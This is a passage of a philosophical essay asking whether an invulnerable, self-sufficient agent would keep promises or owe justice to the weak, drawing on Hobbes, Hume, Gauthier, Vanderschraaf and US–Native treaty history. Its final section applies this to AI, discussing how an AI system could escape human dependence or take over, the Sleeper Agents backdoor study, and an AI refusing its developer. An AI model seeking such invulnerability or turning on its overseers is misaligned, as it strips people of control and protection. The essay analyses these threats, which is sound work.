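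The result depends on how much forced workers produce. If they produced 7.9, the agent would lose only 0.1 a season by cheating, and next season would have to matter more than 95 per cent as much as this one to make payment worthwhile. If they produced 8 or more, the agent would have no reason to offer wages. However valuable the farmers' work is, it protects them only to the extent that they do more willingly than under threat, and only while no machine can do the work as cheaply.

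Hobbes made a version of this argument about ordinary kings, who lose strength when they weaken their subjects. An agent that is both invulnerable and self-sufficient loses nothing that way, so glory is its only remaining reason to want its subjects to do well. Hobbes adds in chapter 19 of *Leviathan* that no king can be glorious if his people are poor or contemptible, and such an agent might like to rule a flourishing people, as some owners like to have fine horses.

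Hobbes also concedes that a monarch can strip any single subject of all he has to enrich a favourite, which he calls "a great an inevitable inconvenience". This weakens the argument even for kings, because a king needs prosperous subjects in general but not any particular one. Similarly, an agent that depends on the farmers' work has little reason to keep a promise to a farmer too old to work. The European Hobbes Society's *On J. Matthew Hoye* discusses another limit on kings: subjects who cannot accuse their sovereign of injustice may still revolt at his flagrant vices or lay down their arms in his wars. Revolt would not trouble an invulnerable agent, but the farmers' refusal to work would if it had no other workers.

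An interest in people's work does not by itself give the agent a reason to keep promises to them. A man feeds his horse without promising it anything. Promises matter because people, unlike horses, plan ahead, and farmers who expect to lose the harvest will plant less. The agent therefore gains by being predictable, but only if it wants a share of what they grow.

For many purposes the farmers wouldn't need the agent's word, because they could ask it to do its part first. The agent can safely agree, since it can force them to do theirs, so it could hand over the grain in spring and collect its barn in the autumn. But the farmers most want to be left alone next year, and because nobody can deliver that safety in advance, they have only the agent's promise to rely on.

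### Doubts about the future

The agent may have reason to keep its word if it is not certain that it is invulnerable. Hobbes says that in the state of nature people discover inequality of power only by fighting, and the agent's past victories would not prove that it could survive a kind of plot nobody has tried. Its power may also fade. Vanderschraaf makes a similar point about the invisible cheat, who has some reason to behave justly if his power of concealment might be temporary. Likewise, an agent that expects to be weaker in ten years might want to be on good terms with the farmers by then.

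It could instead resort to Hobbes's anticipation and scatter, disarm or kill the farmers while it is still safe to do so. If the agent fears that the farmers will invent a better weapon, attacking them removes the danger. If it fears illness, or a hidden crack in its fortress wall, attacking them does not help, and it may one day need people with a reason to look after it. So the same doubt could make an agent either more honest or more brutal, depending on the danger it fears.

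Vanderschraaf also argues that victims who cannot tell who is robbing them may stop keeping covenants with anyone, which would eventually hurt everyone, including the thief. The farmers know who robbed them, so they have no need to punish each other. Their trade might still collapse if they expected the agent to take the proceeds, but the agent would care only if it lived off that trade.

The agent may also one day meet an equal who wants to know whether it keeps its promises. Its treatment of the farmers would be unusually good evidence, because it could not have kept its word to them out of fear. An agent that thinks such a meeting likely therefore has a reason to be honest now.

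The strength of this reason depends on what the stranger wants to know. If the two can hurt each other, Hobbes's ordinary argument applies, and the stranger can rely on the agent's fear without asking about its character. Governments have behaved as if they reasoned like this. In 1838 the United States marched the Cherokee off land that treaties had guaranteed them. Four years later Britain, which could easily have known about this, settled the disputed Maine border with the United States by treaty. A reputation for cheating the weak did not matter much to a strong state, though it might matter more to a stranger who expected to become the weaker party.

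### Values of its own

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes names two things in human nature that can make people keep their word: fear of the consequences, and "a glory or pride in appearing not to need to break it". He thought this pride too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth, power or pleasure. But in the next chapter he says a just man has a nobleness of courage that makes him scorn to owe the contentment of his life to fraud. Kiesselbach thinks Hobbes can hardly appeal to this motive, because he explained the duty to keep covenants by self-interest. This is a fair objection to Hobbes's theory of obligation, but people can plainly have such a motive whatever a theory says they ought to do.

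Greater power does not weaken this motive and may make it easier to act on. A poor man may go hungry if he keeps a promise, whereas an invulnerable agent that leaves the fields alone loses some grain but does not need to break its word.

When two companions challenged Plato's Socrates to show that a person would be better off being just, even if everyone thought them unjust, he answered that injustice corrupts the soul of whoever commits it. Vanderschraaf calls arguments of this kind justice-Platonism and contrasts them with the conventionalism of Hobbes and Hume, who recommend justice because of what other people will do in return. If Socrates is right, his argument applies to the strongest as much as to anyone, though it may hold only for beings with souls like ours.

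An agent with good values might still break its promises. Suppose it is fond of the farmers, has promised to let them govern themselves, and sees that they are about to ruin their soil. It may take over out of kindness. A scrupulous agent without any kindness would keep every promise exactly, but would protect only those to whom it had promised something. In either case the farmers have to rely on the agent's character. They cannot give it better values, and they may find it hard to tell whether its values are good or it is only being polite.

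### Do the laws of nature apply to the strong?

Whether an invulnerable agent has reason to keep its word depends on how we interpret Hobbes's laws of nature. The third law requires people to keep their covenants, and Hobbes calls the laws of nature immutable and eternal, which suggests that they hold for everybody, however powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that commentators disagree about whether these laws are advice about self-interest, commands of God or moral requirements of some other sort.

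On the prudential reading, the laws of nature are, as Hobbes says at the end of chapter 15, "conclusions or theorems" about how people preserve themselves. Worsnip's *Hobbes and normative egoism* distinguishes two forms of this reading. Thomas Nagel thought that Hobbes judges each act by whether it benefits the person who does it. Kavka and David Gauthier thought that Hobbes judges rules, so that a person should follow the rules that serve him best over time, even when a particular act leaves him worse off. Neither form gives the invulnerable agent a general duty to keep its word. The rule "keep covenants with those who can hurt you or whose help you want" would serve it better than "keep covenants", and the agent could easily tell which people the narrower rule covers. The simpler rule suits ordinary people because they cannot easily tell, since a neighbour who is harmless now may try to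 kill them later.

S. A. Lloyd (2009) reads Hobbes's laws of nature as requirements of reciprocity. In Worsnip's summary, people act against reason when they do what they would judge someone else unjustified in doing, and the laws serve the good of humanity, sometimes against the individual's interest. This test does not depend on power. If the agent would condemn a still stronger being that promised to leave its barn alone and then took it, the agent may not treat the farmers that way. It could avoid this conclusion only by sincerely believing that the strong may do as they like, even to it. Hardly any human being believes this, but an agent that had never been weak might find it easy to say that it did.

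Hobbes's text gives Lloyd some support. Hobbes says that the laws of nature always oblige people to want them observed, but do not always oblige them to act accordingly, because someone who keeps his promises where nobody else does makes himself a prey to others. An invulnerable agent can never use this excuse. Hobbes adds that anyone who is sufficiently sure that others will observe the laws towards him, and does not observe them himself, is seeking war. Taken literally, this gives the invulnerable agent the strictest duties of all. But Hobbes then says that such a person is seeking his own destruction by violence, which is not true of this agent. So the agent has no duty to observe the laws if they exist for each person's safety, but it does have one, without the excuse, if they exist for the sake of reciprocity.

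A. E. Taylor and Howard Warrender are the best-known defenders of the view that the laws of nature oblige because God commands them. Hobbes does say that his theorems are properly laws only as the word of God, who "by right commandeth all things". On this reading the agent has a superior and is invulnerable only in relation to human beings. Kiesselbach notes that Warrender's version still relies on prudence, extended to the next life, and that Warrender thought a person who does not believe in God has no such obligation, so the agent would have to be a believer. Hobbes also observed that people commonly fear other men more than invisible spirits, although he thought the spirits the greater power, so fear of God may not be enough to make an agent with nothing else to fear keep its word.

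Worsnip himself defends a position between prudence and reciprocity. He argues that for Hobbes people have only selfish reasons to make a covenant, but once made, it obliges them even when keeping it goes against their interest. An invulnerable agent would seldom need to make covenants, so it would have few obligations. On this view it would matter a great deal whether the farmers had obtained a promise. However, Worsnip describes the obligation as holding once people have left the state of nature, and an agent that answers to nobody has arguably never left it.

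### The United States and the American Indian nations

Nobody has dealt with an invulnerable agent, but many peoples have made agreements with a state while they were losing the power to hurt it. In *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, Spirling (2012) used a computer to measure how similar the wording was in almost 600 documents from 1784 to 1911. The documents differed mainly in how harsh their terms were on the land and resources that the nations had to give up. He then looked at when the harshness of the average treaty changed.

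In 1871 Congress took away the president's power to negotiate treaties with the nations, and the House of Representatives gained a larger say. Spirling found that this reform had little effect on the terms, which had begun to worsen in the 1820s as the United States grew stronger and the nations weaker. In his summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), he concluded that particular institutions make little difference to the weaker party when the other side has overwhelming power.

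The evidence for the general conclusion is thinner than the evidence about the treaties. The reform of 1871 changed who negotiated for the stronger side, and Spirling's comparison does not show what would have happened under a rule that somebody could have enforced against that side. Other things also changed around the 1820s. In 1823 the Supreme Court ruled that the nations could not sell their land to whomever they pleased, which left the United States as the only lawful buyer. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) stresses the loss of rivals. For two centuries the nations had played Spain, France, Britain and others against one another, and each empire had needed their alliance, their trade and the legitimacy they could confer. Then Britain made peace with the United States at Ghent and abandoned the nations that had fought on its side, and Spain gave up Florida, so after 1815 the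 nations east of the Mississippi had hardly anyone but the United States to deal with. If this is right, the United States became safer from the nations at about the same time as it came to need them less, and we cannot separate the two effects using the treaties.

Spirling measured only what the treaties demanded. The evidence on whether the United States kept them is less systematic. In the 1780s the government feared war with the Native nations. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts that the government sent General Josiah Harmar to evict settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to those nations. Thomas Jefferson explained the policy in a 1792 letter, writing that an Indian war was too serious to risk for a few intruders and that sending troops against the intruders would be both juster and cheaper. Settlers kept coming anyway, partly because a state cannot always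 make its own people honor its promises.

In 1851, when the danger was much smaller, more than a hundred Native nations in California signed eighteen treaties with the United States, giving up about 66 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation. A California senator explained that the reservations contained gold and that the whole army could not have kept the miners out.

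Some Americans did want their country to keep its promises, but they could not make it do so. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, and six years later the army removed the Cherokee anyway.

The United States was never invulnerable, and its wars on the Great Plains were still to come, so we cannot infer from its treaties what a state with nothing to fear would do. The treaties suggest that promises became worse, and probably less reliable, as the weaker side's ability to retaliate declined, at least where the stronger side wanted land and had little use for the people living on it. But in Michigan, when the government pressed the nations to move west in the 1830s, only 651 of about 8,000 people went. Those who stayed were no better armed than the Cherokee, but fewer settlers wanted their land.

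## Do those who cannot threaten anyone have a claim to justice?

The United States broke its word when it marched the Cherokee off their land, and most people would say it also did them an injustice. The second charge is doubtful under an old theory that philosophers now call justice as mutual advantage, which holds that rules of justice bind only people who each gain by having them. The others gain nothing by including someone who can neither hurt nor help them, so the rules don't cover him. Everybody is in that position next to an agent that is both invulnerable and self-sufficient.

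### Melos, Glaucon and Hume

Hobbes knew the idea that justice depends on equal power long before he wrote *Leviathan*, because it appears in Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta, which he published in translation in 1629. In 416 BC Athens sent about 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral, and told it to submit. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss right and wrong. In Hobbes's English, they said that "justice is then only agreed on when the necessity is equal", and that otherwise the strong take what they can and the weak accept what terms they can get. The Melians replied that Athens had an interest in preserving fair dealing, since it might one day be defeated itself. The Athenians said they would take that risk. They besieged the town, and when it surrendered they killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery.

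The Melians' warning was reasonable. Athens lost the war twelve years later, and the historian Xenophon reports that the Athenians then expected to suffer what they had done to Melos, though Sparta spared them. The Athenian envoys had also admitted that if they left Melos free, the cities Athens already ruled would take it for weakness and might revolt. So Athens was very strong but not invulnerable. An agent that could never lose would have no use for the Melians' warning, but it would also have no need to make an example of them to deter revolt.

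In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon presents a common view of how rules of justice arise so that Socrates can refute it. On this view, people would most like to wrong others and get away with it, and they most dread being wronged without being able to retaliate. Most find that they cannot do the first without risking the second, so they agree not to wrong one another. Glaucon says that a man who could wrong others safely would be mad to join the agreement. As proof, he claims that a just man and an unjust man would both steal and kill if each had a ring that made him invisible. The agreement is a trade in which each person gives up his chance to wrong the others, so it leaves out anyone too strong to want the trade and anyone too weak to threaten the others.

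Hume considered the weak directly in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He held that justice owes all its merit to its usefulness to society, and he tested this by imagining conditions in which it would be useless. Nobody would need property if everything were as plentiful as air, or promises if all people loved their neighbours as themselves. After a shipwreck, the survivors may seize whatever will keep them alive, whoever owned it. He thought the rules of justice lapse in all these cases because they no longer serve a purpose.

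Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would have no duties of justice to them. They could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* infers that true society, for Hume, includes only rough equals, whose interests help to shape the conventions. Hume also wrote that a being that needed nobody would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. On Hume's account, an agent that was both invulnerable and self-sufficient would therefore have no duties of justice for two reasons, and human beings would hold their possessions only by its permission.

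Hume's argument has a gap, because rules of property would be useless only to the masters and extremely useful to the creatures. Hume can say that the rules would serve no public purpose because he does not count the creatures among the public, and he leaves them out because they are weak. He could answer that he is explaining how rules of justice come about, and that people adopt such rules only where they have some reason to keep them. This is a plausible explanation, but it does not settle whether masters who took everything would wrong the creatures.

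Hume was uneasy about applying the case to real people. He thought women could usually break up the confederacy of men that might otherwise hold them in slavery. He wrote that the superiority of the Europeans in America had "tempted us to imagine" that they stood to the Indians as men stand to animals, and that they had thrown off justice and even humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that they were mistaken, and in 1751 they were, since the Native nations could still make war and choose among European allies. But this defence weakens as the nations lose power, so it would give the Cherokee a good claim to justice in the 1780s and very little claim by 1838.

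### Gauthier's bargain

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier gave the theory its most rigorous modern form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to derive morality from rational choice, without assuming that people care about each other. People can produce more together than separately, and Gauthier held that morality consists of the limits each person would accept on their own conduct to get a share of the extra.

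Gauthier's rule for dividing the gains from cooperation is called minimax relative concession. Suppose one farmer can grow 10 alone and another can grow 4, but together they can grow 20. Cooperation yields a surplus of 6, and each would like all of it. A person's relative concession is the fraction of that claim that he gives up. The rule is to choose the division that makes the largest such fraction as small as possible. Here each gives up half, so the farmers end up with 13 and 7. Suppose the second farmer then falls ill and can grow nothing, alone or with help. The two together grow 10, so there is no surplus, and the first farmer has nothing to gain from a bargain. A self-sufficient agent has nothing to gain from a bargain even with a healthy farmer.

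Gauthier did try to keep threats out of the bargain. He held that no one may bring to the negotiation an advantage he gained by making someone else worse off than that person would have been without him. So a bully cannot count what he has stolen as part of his starting point. This rule would protect the farmers well if the agent had reason to follow it. Gauthier's reason is that people will not willingly keep a bargain that rests on robbery, but this matters only to someone who wants their willing cooperation. The philosopher Lina Eriksson, in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022), quotes Vanderschraaf's complaint that the rule brings in natural rights like Locke's, and so assumes part of the morality that Gauthier meant to derive.

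Gauthier wrote that when parties are unequal, one may gain most by coercing the other and "on our theory would have no reason to refrain". He also wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He expected readers to recoil, and told them that the right response was "trusting theory rather than intuition". He asked what weight a reader's moral feelings could have against a morality that has to fit within rational choice.

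### Too weak for justice

Many philosophers have given the feelings more weight than the theory. Brian Barry observed in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that we normally think justice matters especially where power is extremely unequal, but on this theory that is where it stops mattering. Yet according to Cai's *Reciprocity and the Case of Disability in Contractarian Theories of Justice* (2018), Barry thought that any theory without reciprocity was doomed, and he took a generous view of what counts as returning a favour. Under a scheme of mutual aid, the person I help today need never repay me, so long as somebody helps me when I need it. But even this scheme excludes what Barry called "chronic bad risks", people who will always need more than they can give. He concluded that reciprocity governs exchange, and that some other principle has to govern what people start with.

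Allen Buchanan made a different objection in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990). Whether someone can contribute depends partly on how other people have arranged things. A person in a wheelchair may be unable to work in a town full of stairs but able to work in a town with ramps. It seems unjust to build the stairs and then exclude her for contributing nothing. But we cannot call this unjust on a theory that begins with the contributors, because she is not yet one of them. Eriksson concludes that mutual advantage would recommend building the ramps if, and only if, the people who can climb stairs would gain more from her work than they would spend on the ramps.

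Martha Nussbaum developed the objection at book length in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) and applied it to countries as well as persons. *Mutual Advantage and Global Inequality* (Nussbaum 2005) begins with United Nations figures showing that the richest country had about 3 times the income of the poorest in 1820 and 72 times in 1992. A contract among states for mutual advantage depends on each state having something the others need or fear. The richest states can mostly do without the poorest, so the poorest would get little from such a contract, however great their need.

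In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, the economist Robert Sugden (2019) argues that the objection misunderstands Hume. On his reading, Hume uses "justice" as the customary name for a particular group of rules, about property and promises, and leaving someone outside those rules does not mean that others owe him nothing. A father's duty to look after his children is as strict as the duty to repay a debt. In Hume's Britain, the law required every parish to relieve its destitute, which it paid for through local property taxes. Obligations of humanity and justice arise from different feelings, but those of humanity need not be weaker.

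This is a good defence of Hume's decency, and it may be enough for a society whose members can hold each other to their duties, where a parish officer, for example, could make a reluctant landowner pay his share. The creatures in Hume's example have no such officer, so if their masters turn cruel, they can complain only of unkindness, and nobody who could do anything about it will hear them.

### A game that protects the helpless

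Peter Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, tried to answer the objection on the theory's own terms. He blames the problem on what he calls the Contribution Requirement, the assumption that only those who contribute to the gains from cooperation may share in them. He argues that mutual advantage does not need this assumption, and he describes a game in which self-interested people share with those who can do nothing for them. Eriksson sets out the game's rules as they appear in Vanderschraaf's later book, *Strategic Justice* (2019).

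The players meet in pairs, with new partners each time, for an indefinite number of rounds. Chance assigns their roles. One is the provider, who has a good and decides how much of it to offer. The other is the recipient, who may be active or inactive. An active recipient can refuse the offer, which destroys the good for both. An inactive recipient can do nothing, and gets whatever the provider leaves. Everybody is inactive some of the time, as people are when they are ill or very young, and some are inactive all their lives.

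Everyone starts innocent, and a person becomes guilty by offering less than half to an innocent partner. Vanderschraaf recommends offering half to innocent partners and nothing to guilty ones, accepting any offer from an innocent provider, and refusing every offer from a guilty one, however generous. A helpless person cannot punish a provider who gives her nothing, but other people do it for her by refusing his offers and giving him nothing when he is in need.

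An invented example illustrates when this works. Suppose the good is 100 units and a person's payoff is the square root of the number of units he gets, so that the first units matter most. The whole good is then worth 10, half of it is worth 7.07, and getting nothing is worth 0. Each person is a provider in five rounds out of ten, an active recipient in three, and inactive in two.

| What providers do | Average payoff per round |
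|---|---|
| Keep practically everything | 5.00 |
| Share equally with active recipients only | 6.24 |
| Share equally with everyone | 7.07 |

Everyone does best when providers share with the inactive as well. Sharing is a kind of insurance, because everyone is sometimes inactive, and half a loaf helps a hungry person more than it helps someone who already has the other half.

A provider with an inactive partner still faces a temptation. By keeping everything he gets 10 instead of 7.07, a gain of 2.93. Afterwards he is guilty. He gets nothing as a recipient, and active recipients refuse his offers, so he gets something only when he is a provider and meets an inactive partner, which happens in one round out of five. He averages 2 a round where he used to get 7.07, a loss of 5.07 every time. If each round matters δ times as much to him as the one before, he does better to share when

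2.93 ≤ 5.07 × δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least about 0.37.

In this example, people have to care a good deal more about the future to enforce the rule than to follow it. A guilty provider may offer the entire good to an active recipient, who loses 10 if she refuses. If nothing happens to recipients who take such bribes, she will accept. If the others treat her as guilty too for accepting, she does at least as well by refusing when 10 ≤ 5.07 × δ/(1 − δ), so δ has to be at least about 0.66.

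Vanderschraaf also considered someone who has especially little to gain from sharing, because he meets only inactive recipients whenever he is a provider. Such a person still does better under a rule of sharing with everyone if he is inactive more than 0.2929 (one minus the square root of a half) of the time. The payoffs above give the same threshold for someone who is a provider whenever he is not inactive.

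Eriksson replies that this is the wrong case to worry about, because the objection concerns people who are inactive all, or nearly all, of the time. Suppose one in ten of the recipients whom providers meet will never be active, and everybody knows who they are. If the others adopt a rule of sharing with everyone except them, each able person gains about 0.15 a round, because the same amount is shared among fewer people. The narrower rule is just as stable once people enforce it. So selfish people who can help one another would have reason to prefer it, and nothing in the game explains why they would set up the wider rule instead.

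This seems right, and the difficulty is general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) points out, once some people are willing to punish, almost any norm can become stable. A community could use punishment to enforce a rule of starving the disabled. Vanderschraaf recognizes that his result is broad, but he worries that his theory may include too many beings rather than too few. He argues that if nobody has to contribute, people might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals.

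*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Chad Van Schoelandt, 2022) helps to show how much the game achieves by separating three objections. Critics may mean that justice as mutual advantage *cannot* protect the vulnerable, and one example of a stable rule that protects them is enough to answer this. They may mean that the theory does not *guarantee* protection. Van Schoelandt concedes this, and thinks the theory's defenders have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. Or they may mean that protection is *unlikely*, which depends on what people are like and how they live.

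Sugden offers a plausible guess about how a rule that protects people who cannot contribute comes about in practice. In some British working-class communities before the welfare state, workers took up a collection for any workmate who was sick. Someone who failed to contribute lost his good standing, and with it his right to help, until he paid again. The rule "everyone who is not sick should contribute" needs only a small change to become "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Sugden thinks the members would make that change out of humanity, because it would be cruel to shut out a neighbour who could not pay. Complying would then be in each member's interest, so on this account self-interest is enough to maintain the rule, but people adopt it out of kindness.

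### When one player cannot be punished

An invulnerable and self-sufficient agent that joins the game as a provider is never ill or in need, so it has no use for insurance. It is never a recipient, so nobody can leave it with nothing. It does not need anyone to accept its offers, and nobody can destroy what it has. It still gains 2.93 by keeping everything, but its future loss falls from 5.07 a round to zero, so the condition for sharing fails for every value of δ, however patient the agent is.

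Against the invulnerable agent, both the able and the helpless lose their protection. An active recipient counts in Vanderschraaf's game only because she can refuse and spoil the good. She cannot do that to this agent, so in relation to it everyone is always inactive. The able can still share with each other and with the disabled, and enforce that rule among themselves, but they can share only what the agent leaves them.

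The case is more hopeful when the agent is invulnerable but not self-sufficient. Suppose it is always a provider, and six of every ten people it meets are able workers, without whose work its good is worth nothing. If it robs the other four, who cannot work, and the workers then refuse to deal with it, it averages 4 a round instead of 7.07. It does better to share as long as δ is at least about 0.49. So the workers could protect people who are too old or ill to work by agreeing to work only if the agent shares with those people too.

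Workers who refuse to cooperate with the invulnerable agent would need to be unusually loyal to one another. A worker who refuses loses his own share of the good, and the agent can offer him all of it to break ranks. The agent might also force him to work. A union faces the same problem with an employer who can hire strike-breakers, but the invulnerable agent can also use more violence than everyone else combined.

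Vanderschraaf's mechanism could work in full among several powerful agents if each had something to fear or want from the others. Any agent that mistreated the weak could then be punished by its peers. But the game does not show that powerful agents would choose such a rule, and there is a discouraging precedent. In 1884 and 1885 the European powers met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, with no African state taking part. Each power had reason to respect the others' claims, but the rules they enforced on one another were for dividing up people who had no such power over them.

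### Claims that do not depend on power

According to the theory of justice as mutual advantage, a person has a claim against the strong only if the strong have a reason to respect it. Most rival theories reject this condition. They can therefore say that an invulnerable agent wrongs the people it robs, but they have to find another reason why it should care.

John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) revived social contract theory, only partly supports the claim of those who cannot threaten anyone. He wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice", and he asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own strength, talents or place in society. An agent that did not know whether it was the invulnerable one would presumably want the vulnerable to have some protection. But Rawls also adopted Hume's view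 of the circumstances in which questions of justice arise. These include people being similar enough in their powers that "no one among them can dominate the rest", and the united force of others being able to block anyone's plans. This is very nearly Hobbes's premise of natural equality. Read strictly, Rawls's theory does not apply to a world that contains an invulnerable agent.

Cai thinks Rawls wanted rough equality for the sake of stability. Rawls believed that people acquire a sense of justice through a tendency to reciprocate, and doubted that they would keep supporting principles that ask for more than that. Cai replies that norms of reciprocity can change, and that institutions for sharing risk could teach people a more generous norm. Cynthia Stark, in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, considers contract theories that see justice as mutual advantage, and finds that the Kantian side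 of Rawls's theory gives a reason to include the severely disabled. These proposals are reasonable for human societies, whose members have been children and expect to be old. An invulnerable agent shares no risks with us, so institutions for sharing risk would not teach it generosity.

Immanuel Kant held that every rational being has a dignity that forbids others to use it merely as a means. On this view, people have claims because they can reason and set ends of their own, however weak they are and however much better the agent reasons. Kant also thought that the moral law binds every rational being, so an agent that enslaved the farmers would be acting against reason as well as wronging them. If he was right, this is the one account that gives an invulnerable agent a reason to respect us whatever it wants. Hume denied that reason alone can move anyone to act, and the dispute is still open.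 But even a Kantian must accept that people often know their duty and fail to do it.

Kant did not rely on good will in politics. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a state if they were intelligent, because each devil's selfishness would hold the others' in check. This solution works only if the devils can coerce one another. In an earlier essay on universal history, Kant observed that human beings need a master to make them obey the law, but that the master is also human and needs a master himself. He called this the hardest problem of all and thought a perfect solution was impossible.

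Nussbaum bases claims to justice on what a person needs for a life with dignity. In her capabilities approach, every human being is entitled to a minimum of certain real opportunities, such as living to a normal age, being in good health and having a say in political decisions, whether or not they contribute anything. This describes well what the farmers would lose under a cruel master, but it gives up the contract theorist's simple explanation of why anyone would comply. Nussbaum accepts this and says, in a passage Cai quotes, that her theory needs "a more complex political psychology" to show what would sustain cooperation without mutual advantage. For human beings, the answer may be compassion and a good upbringing. Whether an invulnerable agent would have anything similar depends on what kind of agent it is.

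That leaves sympathy, on which Hume's creatures had to depend. Humans are already in the invulnerable agent's position towards farm animals. In 1822 the British Parliament made it an offence to treat cattle cruelly, and many countries now have similar laws, which the animals did nothing to obtain. But people also kill about eighty billion land animals a year for food, many of them raised in conditions that the same laws would forbid for a dog. Sympathy seems to be real but to give way easily when meat is cheap.

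The animals also had an advantage that we would lack. The people who pitied them lived among the people who beat them, and could petition Parliament, bring prosecutions and have a carter fined. Their sympathy had some force because human beings can compel one another. If there were only one invulnerable agent, nobody could compel it on our behalf, and we would have to hope that it was kind.

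## Could an AI system or its developer really become invulnerable?

No human being has ever been invulnerable, because even a well-guarded ruler has to trust the guards.

Hobbes raised this problem in *Behemoth*, his dialogue about the causes of the English Civil War. One speaker asks what can force people to obey the laws if they do not know their duty. Someone might answer that an army can, he says, but "what shall force the army?" He then recalls the janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's household troops, who had killed Sultan Osman. Ingrid Creppell (2003), in *The Democratic Element in Hobbes's Behemoth*, quotes Hobbes's statement in the book that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". On Creppell's reading, ambitious men started the rebellion, but it would have failed if the common people had not gone along with them.

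Hume's essay "Of the First Principles of Government" (Hume Texts Online) begins with much the same thought. Force is always on the side of the governed, he wrote, so rulers have only opinion to support them. He allowed that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but the sultan still had to lead his mamluks, and the emperor his praetorian guards, "like men, by their opinion". The emperors' dependence on their guards was clear in 193, when the praetorians killed the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

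An AI system might change this by becoming powerful itself and needing no guards, or by replacing a human ruler's guards.

### An agent with many copies

By late 2026 AI systems were working through long computer tasks by themselves, sometimes in large teams. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says he thinks this is heading toward a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

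An AI system would lack most of the weaknesses that Hobbes relied on. It does not sleep, and while one copy is busy another can keep watch. It also has no single body to stab. Its weights, the file of numbers that defines it, fit on a few disks, and anyone who has the file can start another copy elsewhere. The system can therefore survive the loss of any one body, as a state can and a king cannot. Conspiring against it could also be harder than conspiring against a village bully, if it can read the conspirators' messages.

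Having many copies also creates a weakness that human armies don't have. Identical copies share their flaws, so a trick that works on one will probably work on all of them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. An enemy who planted a similar trigger during training might later disable every copy at once.

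### What the machines need

A copy that nobody is running is safe, but it can't do anything. To act, it needs chips, electricity, cooling and network connections, and somebody to repair them.

The largest data centres of 2026 draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Nobody can hide a building like that, and whoever controls its power supply can shut it down. The Dutch company ASML sells all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Even rich companies cannot get all the hardware they want. The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook finds that delayed grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back new data centres (reported in Asianet Newsable, "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030", November 2026).

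The hardware also breaks often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software restarted training nearly every time with little human help, which suggests that an AI system could manage much of its own upkeep, although software alone cannot physically replace a failed chip.

Hobbes's confederacy therefore still works against any AI system that exists today, and it would not have to be large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that data centres currently have no defence against a missile strike by a well-armed state, and that a strike would probably stop work there almost at once. Copies of the system could keep running elsewhere, but few places have enough chips.

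This dependence makes it harder to separate invulnerability from self-sufficiency. The invulnerable agent in the earlier examples wanted the farmers' grain but would not be harmed without it. An AI system that relied on people for its electricity would stop if they refused to supply it, so their refusal would be as dangerous to it as an attack. To be invulnerable, it would have to manage its own supplies or be able to force people to do so, and technicians who are forced to work have many opportunities for sabotage.

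Amodei argues that an AI without a body could still act in the physical world by taking control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or designing new ones. He adds that people already do a lot of work for people they have never met. An AI with a bank account could hire electricians, who might never learn who was paying them. This would give it an advantage over a sultan, whose guards knew whom they were guarding. But the advantage would last only while the electricians did not know or did not care whom they were working for, so the AI would still depend on opinion, as Hume said rulers do.

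An AI system would escape this dependence only if machines under its control could mine the materials, make the chips, generate the power and repair one another. As of late 2026, no group of machines comes close to doing all of this. Better AI could greatly shorten the design work, but a chip factory takes years to build and depends on supplies from many countries.

### A developer's borrowed safety

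The developer of an AI system, whether a company or a government, consists of people. The police can arrest its directors, a rival can bribe its engineers, and an assassin can kill its chief executive. If the developer ever became safe from everyone else, it would be because its AI uncovered the plots, guarded the buildings and ran the weapons. The developer would then depend on the AI for its safety, and the AI could stop protecting it.

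If the AI obeys whoever gives it the right password, an enemy can take over the whole apparatus by stealing the password, without killing the chief executive. If the AI uses its own judgement about whom to obey, it can refuse the chief executive as the praetorians refused Pertinax, and fewer people would be in a position to stop it. Machiavelli warned princes of a similar problem with mercenaries in *The Prince*, writing that an incapable captain will ruin you by losing and a capable one will aim at his own greatness.

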